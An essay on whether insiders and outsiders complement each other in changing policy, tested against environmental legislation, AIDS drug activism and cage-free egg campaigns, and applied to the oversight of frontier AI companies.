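# Does the partnership of insiders and outsiders in policy change carry over to frontier AI?

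## What complementarity claims, and how frontier AI differs

Scholars of social movements and lobbying commonly divide the people who try to change a policy into insiders and outsiders. An insider has regular access to the decision, as an official or as an adviser whom officials trust. An outsider lacks that access and seeks influence through publicity, protest, elections, litigation or boycotts. Many of these scholars think the two achieve more together than either would alone, and campaigners have long treated the idea as practical advice. Since 2023, some people who worry about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the few companies that build them) have urged one another to combine the two. They borrow the idea from older causes, such as animal welfare and women's suffrage, whose insiders and institutions were rather different.

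Whether someone is an insider or an outsider depends on the decision in question. The decisive actor is the person or body that makes the final decision: a legislature, governor, president, attorney general, board or chief executive. A safety researcher at an AI company may be an insider when the chief executive decides whether to release a model, and an outsider, like most citizens, when a state senate votes on a bill about such releases. Researchers in that position are employee insiders. Their access depends on their job at the firm whose conduct is at issue, and they usually own shares in it.

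### A test for complementarity

"More together than either alone" can mean two things, and only the more demanding one is complementarity. Write p(I,O) for the chance that a campaign succeeds. I is 1 if somebody does inside work and 0 if nobody does; O records outside pressure in the same way. Inside work and outside pressure are complements when

p(1,1) − p(1,0) − p(0,1) + p(0,0) > 0.

Rearranged, the condition is p(1,1) − p(0,1) > p(1,0) − p(0,0), which means that inside work raises the chance of success by more when outsiders are pressing than when they are not. If the two sides are equal, the effects of the two efforts add up. If the left side is smaller, the efforts are substitutes, and each does less good when the other is present. All the probabilities below are invented.

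| | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Neither, p(0,0) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Inside work only, p(1,0) | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Outside pressure only, p(0,1) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Both, p(1,1) | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| Value of the sum | 0.15 | −0.03 |

For the complements, the sum is 0.35 − 0.15 − 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. Inside work adds 10 percentage points by itself and 25 when combined with pressure. For the substitutes, only the chance with both efforts changes, to 0.17, and the sum falls to −0.03. A campaign with both still does better than a campaign with one (17% against 15% or 10%), so the loose version of the claim still holds. But pressure adds only two points to inside work, compared with five by itself. Substitution is likely where either effort would be enough. For example, a march adds little if advisers have already persuaded the minister. Pressure can also do harm, making p(1,1) lower than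 p(1,0), if the minister would rather refuse than appear to give in.

A victory in which insiders and outsiders both took part does not establish complementarity, because such victories occur in both the substitutes column and the complements column. If outside pressure never turns a win into a loss, inside work alone would have produced 15 of every 17 joint victories among the substitutes and 15 of every 35 among the complements. Someone who studies a single victory sees a lobbyist with a draft and a crowd outside in either case. Testing for complementarity also requires the probabilities of success with insiders alone, with outsiders alone and with neither, which belong to campaigns that nobody ran. This is an instance of the attribution problem, the difficulty of telling whose effort caused an outcome when several actors pushed at once. Collecting many victories does not remove the problem,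 since insiders and outsiders both prefer to spend their effort where success already looks close. Within a single case, more useful evidence would be a refusal that turned into consent when the second group arrived, or a similar campaign that lacked one of the two groups.

### Four mechanisms

Researchers and campaigners have proposed several reasons why the net effect of combining insiders and outsiders should be positive, four of which recur. Each depends on assumptions about how independent the insider is, who the target is and the timing of events.

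Pressure from outsiders can make an insider's compromise attractive. A company that would lose 2 units by accepting a compromise, and nothing by refusing, will refuse. If outsiders create a one-in-four chance of a boycott that would cost it 12, refusing carries an expected loss of 3, and accepting becomes the better choice (these numbers, too, are invented). Without the insider's offer, the threat might have produced only a standoff. For this to work, the insider must be independent enough to propose terms that outsiders would accept, because a company that expects the boycott to continue regardless gains nothing by settling. The company must also have something that pressure can damage, and the offer must be available while the threat is still credible.

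Mobilization can also inform officials about what voters want. *The public, the protester, and the bill* (Bernardi, Bischof and Wouters, 2020) argues that because politicians want re-election and cannot attend to everything, a protest may draw their attention to an issue the public already cares about. This idea has some experimental support. Belgian politicians who read invented news stories about protests moved towards the protesters' position, most of all when the protest was large and its message united, according to Climate Emergency Fund's *Review of Impacts of Climate and Environmental Protest* (2026). The fund finances climate activism, so it has an interest in the answer. The insider needs to have a proposal ready when the official starts looking for one. This takes less independence than bargaining does, though an insider with a stake in the status quo can explain the protest away.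 The mechanism assumes a target who answers to voters, and it should work best when an election is near.

Radicals can make moderates look reasonable. In what is called a radical flank effect, more radical groups raise or lower support for moderate groups in the same cause. Support can rise when a decision-maker who dislikes the radicals makes concessions to the moderates in the hope of isolating the radicals. For this to happen, the moderate insiders must be visibly separate from the radicals, and the decision-maker must care about the difference. The decision-maker must also be aware of the radicals before making up its mind about the moderates. The effect can turn negative where the public sees the whole cause as one group, though laboratory experiments and surveys around real protests have produced conflicting results on how often that happens.

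Finally, insiders can turn a demand into workable text. A crowd can ask the government to slow AI down, but a statute has to specify which models it covers, who measures them and what the penalty is. In *Where and How Do Movements Matter?*, a study of the US environmental movement, Johnson, Agnone and McCarthy (2006) describe how a movement's own scientists, lawyers and lobbyists become standing partners of lawmakers, supplying information and sometimes drafting the bill. If a demand fails without text and text fails without a demand, then p(1,0), p(0,1) and p(0,0) are all zero and the sum equals p(1,1), which is the purest form of complementarity. But this mechanism depends more than any other on the insider's independence. The person who drafts the exemptions decides which firms are exempt, so a drafter who depends on a regulated firm makes regulatory capture possible, where regulation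 serves the firms it is meant to restrain. The target also has to be a body that needs text, typically a legislature or an agency. And since drafting comes late, outsiders must stay interested through months of work on details.

### Measurements from environmental politics

The best-known numbers come from Jon Agnone, a sociologist at the University of Washington, who in 2007 compared the effects of protest, public opinion and institutional advocacy on US federal environmental legislation between 1960 and 1998. He took his data on protests from *The New York Times*. According to an activist's summary in Grist's *Where does our power originate*, each protest raised the likelihood of pro-environmental legislation by 1.2%, and a moderate level of protest raised the yearly rate of adoption by 9.5%. On a base of 20 laws, a 1.2% rise is about a quarter of one law. Agnone also found that public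 opinion influenced legislators more when there were protests, an effect he called amplification.

That interaction is between protest and public opinion, and neither is inside work. Agnone found that institutional advocacy, such as lobbying and court cases, had little effect. When he presented an earlier version of the analysis, he said politicians respond to people "going to the streets, not by schmoozing elected officials", according to University of Washington's *Research shows protests get action on the environment* (2004). That version covered 406 laws from 1960 to 1994 and estimated that each protest increased the number passed by 2.2%, nearly double the later figure, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on the data and the model. The 2004 analysis also found that protest had a small effect compared with party control and election timing. A bill was 75% more likely to pass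 when Democrats controlled both houses of Congress, and more than 200% more likely in a congressional election year.

Johnson, Agnone and McCarthy (2010) later tested the combination of inside and outside work directly in *Movement organizations, synergistic tactics and environmental public policy*, using congressional hearings and environmental laws from 1961 to 1990. Every kind of movement activity was associated with more hearings, and the growth of national organisations had the strongest association. They found evidence of direct influence on the passage of laws only when protest and institutional activity were both high. Their 2006 draft had also found the synergy in the passage of laws, not in agenda-setting.

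The draft used Poisson regression, a model for counts in which effects multiply, and this changes how its results bear on the test above. In the invented numbers, inside work triples the chance of success, from 0.05 to 0.15, and pressure doubles it, from 0.05 to 0.10. A model of this type with no interaction would predict six times 0.05, or 0.30, for the two together, and the sum is already positive at 0.10. So as long as neither effort does harm by itself, a positive interaction in such a model is more than complementarity requires, and a null result leaves the question open.

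This is the closest the literature comes to confirming the claim, but the evidence comes from one movement in one country, over a period when nearly all the relevant activity rose at once. Foundings of environmental organisations peaked in 1970, the year of the first Earth Day and the opening of the Environmental Protection Agency, and more than thirty major environmental laws followed within the decade. A common cause behind the lobbying, the protest and the laws could produce the same pattern. *Cross-Cutting Influences of Environmental Protest and Legislation* (Olzak and Soule, 2009), which covers the same thirty years, found that protest had no direct effect on the passage of laws, while institutional activity increased the rate of hearings. Three analyses of much the same record therefore disagree on whether protest had an effect by itself, in combination with other activity, or not at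 all.

Bernardi and colleagues tested the amplification idea on a broader set of data, with 1,111 observations covering twelve issues in Germany, Spain, Britain and the United States in years between 1974 and 2011. They measured the change in each issue's share of the year's legislation, which reflects attention to the issue but not whether the laws pleased the protesters. An issue's share tended to grow the year after more people named it the country's most important problem. Protest had no detectable effect, and the interaction between protest and public priorities was positive but indistinguishable from zero (0.058, with a standard error of 0.086). When they tested each issue separately, they did find amplification for education, housing and unemployment. Twelve separate tests at the usual significance threshold would produce about 0.6 false positives on average, so these three results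 are suggestive but not decisive.

Lobbying researchers have reached a similarly conditional answer. *Lobbying strategies and success* (De Bruycker and Beyers, 2018) combined a media analysis with more than 200 interviews about 78 European Union proposals. Neither inside nor outside lobbying was inherently more successful. Outside lobbying, or going public, helped when the lobbyist's position already had popular support in the media debate and when the lobbyist worked in a coalition.

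All these studies assume that inside and outside work are distinct activities. Many accounts of complementarity also assume that each organisation does only one or the other. Wagner, Ocelík and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the insider outsider approach to advocacy*, dispute the second assumption. They identified the organisations that take part in national climate policy in Czechia (132), Finland (96), Ireland (57) and Sweden (99), and between 2014 and 2016 asked each which of seven strategies it used often. Four were insider strategies: lobbying, formal policymaking work such as testimony or drafting, technical analysis, and discussion forums. The three outsider strategies were media publicity, petitions and letters, and street mobilization. Between 69% and 91% of the organisations replied, depending on the country. The researchers then used a statistical network model to test whether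 two organisations were more likely to share a strategy if they collaborated or held similar beliefs about policy.

In all four countries, allies used similar strategies, but an organisation's type was a poor guide to its strategy. In their summary of *Challenging the insider outsider approach to advocacy*, Wagner, Ocelík and colleagues point out that environmental groups lobby as well as demonstrate, and that fossil fuel companies run media campaigns as well as lobbying. They had considered the possibility that allies divide the work, with those who have access lobbying and the rest marching, but if that were the usual pattern, allies' strategies would differ. The survey is a snapshot, so it cannot establish whether collaboration leads to similar strategies or the reverse, and it left out small groups with few resources. It also measured what organisations do, not whether they succeed, so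 allies might be neglecting a division of labour that would serve them well.

The finding also extends to an earlier movement outside climate policy. King and Cornwall (2005), in *Specialists and Generalists*, found that American state suffrage movements between 1866 and 1918 mixed insider and outsider tactics and changed course mainly after a major defeat. It therefore makes more sense to ask who had access to a given decision, and how they used that access, than to sort organisations into insiders and outsiders in advance.

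### Four features of frontier AI

Many of the people with the best access to decisions about frontier AI work for the companies that regulation would bind. They depend on their employer, whereas a lobbyist for an environmental group depends on members and donors. *Let's have more partial insiders*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists the ties: non-disclosure agreements, equity, the awkwardness of criticising colleagues, and a sense of identity bound up with the company. These ties reduce the independence that bargaining and drafting require. Employees may propose only what their employer would accept anyway, and outsiders may then decline to treat the result as a compromise. Yet the same job can give them knowledge that no outside lobbyist has, such as what the company has tested and what it plans to train next. The company also needs its researchers. If enough of them threaten to leave,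 they exert pressure while also doing inside work, a possibility that the older studies hardly consider. It therefore matters in any dispute whether the employees had leverage over the company or the company had leverage over them.

Expertise is scarce as well. By the 1970s, the US environmental movement employed its own scientists and lawyers. In frontier AI, much of the relevant knowledge, including how a company trains its newest models and what went wrong in testing, stays inside the company. Officials who need a workable text may have nobody to ask except the firms or people who recently left them, so the danger of regulatory capture is greatest where insiders are most needed. Scarcity could nevertheless strengthen complementarity. If outside pressure achieves almost nothing without someone who understands the technology, p(0,1) is close to p(0,0), and a single independent expert who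 can write a definition that holds up may greatly help a large campaign. Much depends on who drafted a given rule, who paid them, and whether anyone without a stake could check their work.

The salience of AI, meaning the amount of attention that the public and politicians give it, rises in bursts, as it does for many issues. This makes it hard for insiders and outsiders to act at the same time. In the four-country data of Bernardi and colleagues, legislation responded to the public's priorities a year later, with no significant response within the same year, which the researchers attribute to the slowness of lawmaking. Public alarm that lasts six weeks may be over before a committee has a draft. But insiders who wrote their text in a quiet year can present it during the few weeks in which a legislator will read it. The dates usually show which of these happened, if one can find out when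 the proposal was first ready.

Companies also make many of the decisions themselves. Whether to release a model, or how long to test it, may never come before a legislature. A company can even write its own rules, in a published safety framework that sets out how it will test its models and what it will do when they reach dangerous capabilities. Chief executives do not stand for election, so what a protest shows about voters matters to them only as a forecast of future regulation or lost business. The American evidence is also less applicable to companies, because Johnson and colleagues counted hearings and laws, and AI companies hold neither hearings nor votes. Other mechanisms might work better on a company, since it can lose customers, investors and recruits, and an insider who works there may be able to speak to the decision-maker in person. But a company can often withdraw a concession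 once the pressure has gone, more easily than a legislature can repeal a statute, so a promise that is still in force after the campaign ends is better evidence of influence than its announcement.

### Beliefs and incentives

Some people in AI safety, the field that works to prevent harm from advanced AI, have proposed a division of labour suited to a situation where companies are the decisive actors. They think insiders are better placed to improve a company's beliefs, and outsiders its incentives. Safety-minded employees can see unpublished results and discuss risks with the leadership as colleagues. Changing incentives is more adversarial because it means persuading the public, the government or other staff to impose consequences for careless conduct. A company can use employees' jobs and equity to pressure those who try this, and non-disclosure agreements limit what they may say in public.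 Officials may also discount what employees tell them. If staff run the tests for dangerous capabilities, a sceptic can suspect them of hiding a result to avoid regulation or of inflating it to create excitement.

The division is not clean, as its proponents concede. Telling a government about a risk improves the government's beliefs and, through them, the company's incentives. Employees can also change incentives if they have prestige or can credibly threaten to resign or blow the whistle. Insiders' beliefs are not reliably better, either. A small group working fast and in secret may convince itself on thin evidence that its model is safe, and knowing that outsiders will examine the argument gives it a reason to be careful. The proposal also assumes that some insiders care. In a company where none do, outsiders would have to address the leadership directly, with little knowledge of how the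 company trains its models.

Two groups that are good at different things are not necessarily complements, since their separate contributions might merely add up. But careful conduct plausibly requires both an accurate belief about the danger and a reason to act on it. A chief executive who believes that a model is dangerous may release it anyway if delay would lose the market. One who fears a scandal but does not understand the danger may settle for the appearance of safety. If careful conduct does require both, the sum in the test is positive.

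There are also reasons to expect insiders and outsiders to weaken each other's work. Advocates of a pause in AI development have objected that safety-minded people who take jobs at AI companies confuse the public, because few would expect someone to help build something they consider dangerous. If so, inside work weakens outside pressure. Insiders, in turn, have voiced the fear that uncooperative campaigners will lead companies to shut out everyone associated with the cause.

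Some people fit neither description. *Let's have more partial insiders* draws attention to people who have some of an employee's access without working for the company, including outside testers such as the research organisation METR and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They may see a model before its release and remain free to criticise the company that built it, and the essay advises them not to give up that freedom for better access. But a company that grants access voluntarily can also withdraw it, so their independence depends partly on the company.

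## AIDS activists and drug regulators

The American AIDS movement is the best-known case of outsiders overcoming a barrier of expertise. In the mid-1980s, officials and medical researchers decided which AIDS drugs to test, which patients could take part, and how much proof a drug needed before doctors could prescribe it. By the early 1990s, activists who had mostly started without scientific training were voting members of the committees that planned the government's AIDS trials.

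The two federal agencies that mattered most were the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which drugs companies may sell, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for medical research. One NIH institute, led by Anthony Fauci, ran a national network of AIDS trials. In early 1987 the FDA approved AZT, the first drug against the AIDS virus. AZT was toxic and did not cure anyone, and no other antiviral was close to approval. At about the same time, the playwright Larry Kramer and others in New York founded the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power (ACT UP), which specialised in theatrical protest and soon had chapters across the country.

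### From the street to the committee room

On 11 October 1988, ACT UP and its allies protested at the FDA's headquarters in Maryland. *Impure Science* (Epstein, 1996) reports more than a thousand protesters and 200 arrests, while the ACT UP Oral History Project's *Seize Control of the FDA* estimates the crowd at about 1,500. The Nation's *AIDS Movement Seizes Control* reported at the time that the protesters shut the agency for the day, chanting "We're the experts, let us in!" They had prepared a 35-page handbook on how the FDA approves drugs and what they thought was wrong with it. Their demands included access to any drug that had passed Phase I, the first small trials for safety, and an end to trials in which some patients unknowingly received a placebo.

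Two weeks later, a small group of activists met FDA officials. David Barr, a lawyer in ACT UP, told Epstein that this meeting was very different from earlier ones because the officials had seen the crowd and because the activists now understood the issues. The activists picked about five points to discuss and left out their other demands.

Barr was describing complementarity, but the FDA was also under pressure from conservatives at the Heritage Foundation, *The Wall Street Journal* and the White House, who had long wanted looser drug regulation. The agency had also started making concessions before the protest took place. In July 1988, its commissioner announced that patients could import small quantities of unapproved AIDS drugs for their own use.

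The campaign at the NIH gives better evidence. Activists wanted seats on the committees that chose which trials to fund, and many of the researchers on those committees objected. After ACT UP members walked uninvited into a meeting in late 1989, officials offered them a separate advisory group, which the activists rejected as a token. On 21 May 1990, a thousand demonstrators protested at the NIH campus and police arrested 82. By the end of a yearlong campaign, Fauci had opened all the network's meetings and given 22 community representatives committee seats. A limited offer became a real concession after outside pressure, and people who could use the seats were ready to take them. Fauci might have conceded anyway, since in 1989 he had already told his deputy to get the researchers used to the idea. If so, the protest may have mattered mainly by helping him overrule his colleagues.

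Until the early 1990s, the same activists often worked as both insiders and outsiders. Before the NIH protest, one of its organisers suggested having dinner with Fauci to warn him about it and assure him that the activists still wanted to talk. Fauci later told a newspaper that he was surprised to hear "irrational" language on the street from people he knew from meetings.

### How laypeople gained credibility

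Protest could get activists into meetings, but it could not make researchers take their views on trial design seriously. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) identifies four ways activists won credibility with researchers.

The activists began by learning the vocabulary. Mark Harrington, a freelance writer who became a leader of ACT UP's treatment committee in New York, stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary for other members. Activists often started with the protocol of a trial that patients had been asked to join, then worked back to how the drug acted, the biology of the virus and the agencies' rules. They had some professional help, notably from Iris Long, a pharmaceutical chemist who taught new recruits. Once the activists could discuss the details, researchers felt professionally obliged to answer their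 arguments. This took time. Douglas Richman, a virologist, recalled that he would have punished a medical student for the inaccuracies in Harrington's first lecture to the trials network, but he came to regard Harrington as an important contributor.

The activists also spoke for people whose cooperation the trials needed. A trial fails if too few patients enrol or if those who do ignore the protocol. Many patients joined mainly to get a drug, and some reportedly shared pills, secretly took other medicines or dropped out when they learned they were on a placebo. Restrictive entry rules made recruitment harder. At one New York site, researchers screened 150 people for trials of a drug called ddI and found three eligible. Activists knew what patients would accept, and could explain a trial to them or tell them to avoid it. Epstein borrows a term from the sociologist Bruno Latour and calls them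 an "obligatory passage point" between researchers and their subjects.

Martin Delaney, who ran a treatment information group in San Francisco called Project Inform, used this dependence to argue for wider access. Researchers feared that nobody would volunteer for a trial if the drug were available elsewhere. Delaney told a meeting of infectious disease specialists in 1988 that the restrictions were ruining the trials, because people who enrolled out of desperation had a strong reason to cheat. He argued that volunteers who could get the drug elsewhere would be more likely to follow the rules. The cheating may have been less common than he implied, since blood tests in one large AZT trial suggested that few patients shared drugs. But the argument appealed to the researchers' interests, and Fauci, who attended the meeting, adopted Delaney's conclusion the next year.

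In several disputes, the activists joined a side that already had scientific support. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, a professor of medicine at Yale, had distinguished between "fastidious" trials, which use very similar patients to get a clear answer, and "pragmatic" trials, which allow the variation found in ordinary medical practice. Activists favoured the pragmatic approach because fastidious rules excluded people who had unusual blood results or took other prescribed medicines. Some government statisticians also favoured it. David Byar argued that other medicines would not invalidate a comparison as long as researchers assigned patients to treatments at random. His colleague Susan Ellenberg picked up ACT UP's *A National AIDS Treatment Research Agenda* (1989) at a conference in Montreal, found parts of it sensible, and later invited activists to join her working group on statistics. Researchers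 also persuaded activists. By 1991 Jim Eigo, a leading critic of placebos, accepted that a short placebo trial was sometimes the quickest way to answer an important question.

Finally, the activists combined moral arguments with technical ones. Black and Latino patients made up 42% of American adults with AIDS but only 20% of participants in the NIH network's trials. Activists argued that broader recruitment would be fairer and would produce results that applied to everyone who might take the drug. Researchers who wanted a uniform group of subjects had to answer both arguments.

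### What they won

| Date | Change | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| June 1989 | Support for a "parallel track": free experimental drugs for patients unable or unwilling to join a trial | Fauci, with the drug's manufacturer |
| By October 1990 | Growing acceptance of looser trial entry rules, including for patients on other medicines | Trial researchers and statisticians |
| 1991 | Approval of ddI on early evidence | FDA, after a 5–2 vote by its advisers |
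| April 1992 | Accelerated approval as a formal policy | FDA |
| June 1992 | Approval of ddC, for use with AZT, under that policy | FDA |

According to POZ's *All in Good Time*, 5,000 people with AIDS soon received ddI through the parallel track. Researchers still completed the trials, although critics had predicted that wider access would draw away the participants.

Faster approval depended on changing what counted as evidence. Trials of AIDS drugs had measured deaths and serious infections, which could take years to accumulate. Activists proposed using a surrogate marker, a laboratory measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. The leading candidate was the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV depletes. Ellenberg pointed out that although a falling CD4 count predicts that a patient will get sicker, a drug that raises the count will not necessarily make the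 patient live longer. Under accelerated approval, a company could sell a drug based on its effect on such a marker while it did further studies, and the FDA could withdraw the drug if those studies failed.

*AIDS Activists Pave the Way* (Highleyman, 2021) credits protests "coupled with insider meetings" for both the parallel track and accelerated approval. This is plausible for the parallel track, because Eigo and other activists had designed the scheme, and Kramer helped secure Fauci's support in private while others disrupted the Montreal conference. Credit for accelerated approval is harder to assign, because Vice President Dan Quayle's council on deregulation had also endorsed the idea and drug companies stood to gain from earlier sales.

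### The costs

Access to officials divided the movement. Members of ACT UP's women's caucus in New York had to stage a sit-in to get a meeting with one of Fauci's deputies, and were furious to find members of the treatment committee on their way to a social event with the same officials. Some proposed a six-month moratorium on meeting government officials. The core of the treatment committee refused to give up the access it had fought for and left to form the Treatment Action Group, or TAG, in 1992. Knowledge also gave some activists higher status than others. Epstein quotes another sociologist's distinction between "lay expert" and "lay lay" activists, and notes that the experts were mostly well-educated white men, much like the researchers they dealt with.

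Some groups also took money from the industry. In 1992 Burroughs Wellcome, which made AZT, gave Project Inform $150,000 for computer equipment. TAG accepted a small donation and arranged a $1 million grant from the company for community-based research. Epstein found little or no sign that insiders had been fundamentally co-opted, and TAG's later sharp criticism of drugs approved on thin evidence supports this.

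The doubts grew in 1993. European researchers had followed 1,749 infected people without symptoms in a trial called Concorde, giving AZT to half of them at once and to the rest only when they fell ill. Immediate treatment raised CD4 counts, but three-year survival was 92% with immediate treatment and 93% with deferred treatment. However, 282 people in the deferred group had started AZT early, which could have hidden a benefit. In June, researchers reported on a large American trial of AZT and ddC, a combination that the FDA had approved the year before while the trial was still running. Serious illness or death occurred in 42% of patients on AZT alone, 43% on ddC alone and 39% on both, and the differences were not statistically significant.

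By 1994 TAG was warning that accelerated approval encouraged companies to produce more mediocre drugs and that some companies were neglecting the follow-up studies. It wanted larger trials, with as many as 5,000 patients. San Francisco activists replied that dying people needed options now, and that their New York colleagues had begun to think like scientists. In a later essay in The Nation, *Patient Rights Groups Are Learning the Wrong Lessons From ACT UP*, a veteran of the campaign recalls that access to drugs was never enough: "We needed rigorous evidence that they worked." But accelerated approval also helped promising drugs. In late 1995 the FDA used it for saquinavir, the first of a new class that the agency's commissioner called the most active drugs yet seen against the virus.

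### What AI outsiders lack

Public agencies made most of the decisions that AIDS activists won. In at least one dispute where a company made the key decisions, the same activists achieved much less. Hoffmann-La Roche postponed the first human trial of a promising new type of drug in 1991, without giving a reason that its outside researchers could understand. Activists could not find out whether the company's doubts were scientific or commercial. They resigned from its advisory board and threatened a boycott in early 1993. Later that year, the company reported that the drug had shown no benefit at the dose tested. Companies make many more of the important decisions in frontier AI than they did in AIDS treatment.

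AIDS activists wanted drugs to reach patients sooner, which suited manufacturers and opponents of regulation. People who want AI companies to delay a model or accept outside inspection have fewer natural allies in business, because their demands are likely to cost the companies money.

Secrecy is a further obstacle for outsiders in AI. AIDS activists could read journals, attend conferences and examine trial protocols, and in 1992 Harrington and a colleague read every AIDS grant the NIH had funded. Outsiders can learn the vocabulary of AI in much the same way, and some are already trained researchers, but they cannot learn through study alone what a company found when it tested an unreleased model.

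Outside evaluators such as METR are the closest counterpart to the AIDS activists on the trial committees. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most such evaluators rely on public information and products, so they often cannot tell under what conditions a company ran a test, or whether it softened or withheld a bad result. Some get deeper access, usually through individual contracts whose terms are rarely public, but the developer can substantially influence what they examine, when, and what they publish. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that carry out these evaluations, so they have an interest in the field's growth but also know the contracts first-hand.

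The paper sets out four levels of assurance and places the best current practice at the lowest. It recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors would see more private information and rely less on the company's word. The top two levels are not yet feasible, and auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest.

Independent testing is useful to an AI company, but it does not give outsiders the leverage that patients had. Drug trials could not run without patients, whereas an AI company can test its own models or choose a more accommodating evaluator. An evaluator that withdraws loses access to the model and may do the company very little harm. Companies do need customers, but customers are numerous and hard to organise, and a company can keep developing its models while some of them leave.

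Evaluators would have more power if companies could not do business without their approval. Brundage and colleagues propose that governments require audits of the AI systems they buy and require developers, as a condition of government contracts, to carry explicit insurance for AI risks. Insurers would then have a reason to ask for audits too, and a company could lose a contract or its insurance over a critical report. Evaluators would still need to be independent of the companies that paid them, so the paper also recommends disclosure of financial ties, limits on shopping around for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry.

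## Pressure aimed at companies: caged hens and AI laboratories

AIDS activists achieved little against Hoffmann-La Roche, but campaigners in other fields have changed what companies do without waiting for a law. One of the best-documented examples is the campaign to get egg-laying hens out of cages. In 2014 about 17 million American hens, or 6% of the flock, lived outside cages, according to Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds animal welfare work. By the summer of 2026 nearly half did. Some campaigners threatened companies' brands while others negotiated with their executives. In 2025, small groups of protesters tried to put similar pressure on AI companies, with much less success.

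### Pledges and hens

The Humane Society of the United States did much of the early negotiating. Fortune (2015) reported that the group had worked with nearly 100 corporations over the previous decade. In the few months before the article appeared, the country's three largest food service companies, Aramark, Sodexo and Compass Group, agreed to switch more than a billion eggs to cage-free suppliers.

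Other groups, such as The Humane League, were more willing to attack a company in public. *Tactics In Practice*, a review by Faunalytics, a research group that advises animal advocates, describes their methods. These include undercover investigations, hostile publicity and "secondary targeting", which means putting pressure on a company's suppliers and business partners when the company itself will not talk. The friendlier work is helping a company find suppliers, agree a timetable and take credit for the change. Faunalytics recommends that groups alternate between "good cop" and "bad cop" roles, and many do some of both.

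Pledges increased quickly after these groups began a coordinated push in early 2015. Lewis Bollard, who worked on farm animal welfare at Open Philanthropy, counted more than 200 American companies that had promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens, including all of the 25 largest grocers and 16 of the 20 largest fast-food chains. Open Philanthropy provided most of the campaigns' funding through $3 million in grants to four groups, including The Humane League and the Humane Society, so the same donor paid for both threats and negotiations. Open Philanthropy's *Despite setbacks, battery cages are on the retreat* later put the worldwide total at more than 2,700 companies, most with a 2025 deadline.

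The timing suggests that the campaigns caused many of these pledges. Faunalytics describes a 2018 investigation by Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises donors. The investigation found that many large companies announced their pledges right after a campaign targeted them. Some did so in joint press releases with the campaigners, and the announcements stopped in periods without campaigns. But ten states have also banned cages or restricted the sale of eggs from caged hens, and The Washington Post's *How eggs became a victory for the animal welfare movement* credits ballot measures, food trends and the internet as well as the company campaigns.

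A study of 44 countries over 13 years, designed to separate the effect of pledges from that of laws, linked each new pledge to a rise of 0.035 percentage points in the share of hens outside cages. At that rate, 200 pledges would account for seven points, or about a sixth of the American rise since 2014. The true contribution could well be larger, because the American pledges came from unusually big buyers.

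It is harder to tell whether threats and negotiation complemented each other, because most of this evidence doesn't separate them. The closest to a useful test is the grocery chain Ahold Delhaize, where a company that had refused agreed after it came under pressure. It postponed its 2025 deadline, campaigners attacked it publicly, and it then committed to a new deadline of 2032. The earlier pledge had not held the company to its date, and even the public pressure only secured a deadline seven years later than the original.

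By July 2025, companies had fulfilled 92% of the cage-free pledges due by 2024, up from 89% a year before, according to Sarfas's *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*, written for The Humane League. The largest group of deadlines came in 2025. By February 2026, companies had met only 64% of all the pledges due by the end of 2025, Faunalytics reports. That figure includes the earlier pledges, so the rate for the 2025 deadlines alone must be lower. It would be about 35% if the two groups of pledges were the same size.

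These rates also count companies, not hens, so a small restaurant chain that keeps its pledge offsets a supermarket that breaks one. Kroger, a supermarket chain, missed its 2025 deadline, according to Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare*. *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust*, a Humane League press release (Ohlemeier, 2026), reports that among food manufacturers, Hershey and Campbell's have completed the change, while Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods have quietly removed their policies.

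A more complicated demand fared much worse. Since 2016, campaigners have asked companies to sign the Better Chicken Commitment, which covers chickens raised for meat. It requires more space, better housing, less painful slaughter, slower-growing breeds and outside verification. Companies had fulfilled 6% of the pledges due by 2025, and in North America only 1%. The chicken campaign is newer than the cage-free campaign, has five requirements instead of one, and is difficult for outsiders to check. Cost alone does not obviously explain the difference, since Faunalytics puts the extra production cost at 6% to 22% for these chickens and at least 8% to 19% for cage-free eggs.

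The American flock has changed a great deal all the same.

| | Hens outside cages | Share of flock | Hens in cages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 17 million | 6% | about 270 million |
| June 2025 | 130.6 million | 45.7% | 154.9 million |
| June 2026 | 148.8 million | about 48% | about 163 million |

The 2025 figures come from The Humane League's *The Tipping Point* (2025). For 2026, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA 2026) estimates the number of cage-free hens, and its *Chickens and Eggs* (2026) gives a total of 312 million hens laying eggs for eating. Subtracting the cage-free hens from the total gives the number of caged hens, which rose by about 8 million during the year as farmers rebuilt flocks that bird flu had reduced. The latest monthly figure is a record 150.7 million cage-free hens in August 2026, almost 48% of the market, but Vesper, a market data company, thinks growth looks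 saturated. About 75% of American hens would have to be cage-free for companies to meet all their pledges.

### When a company gives in

Economists call this kind of campaign private politics, because activists try to change a company's behaviour directly instead of asking a government to do it. A standard model comes from Baron and Diermeier (2007), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*. An activist makes a demand, offers a reward for meeting it and threatens harm if the company refuses. Write x₀ for what the company does now, x_D for what the activist demands, and π(x) for the company's profit when it does x. If the reward is worth r and the harm would cost h, the company concedes when

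π(x_D) + r ≥ π(x₀) − h.

The left side is what the company earns if it agrees and the right side is what it earns if it refuses. Writing c for π(x₀) − π(x_D), the profit it gives up by conceding, the condition becomes

r + h ≥ c.

Without a reward, the company concedes when the expected harm from the campaign at least equals the cost of conceding. Negotiators mostly provide the reward, through praise, technical help and introductions to suppliers, while confrontational groups provide the harm.

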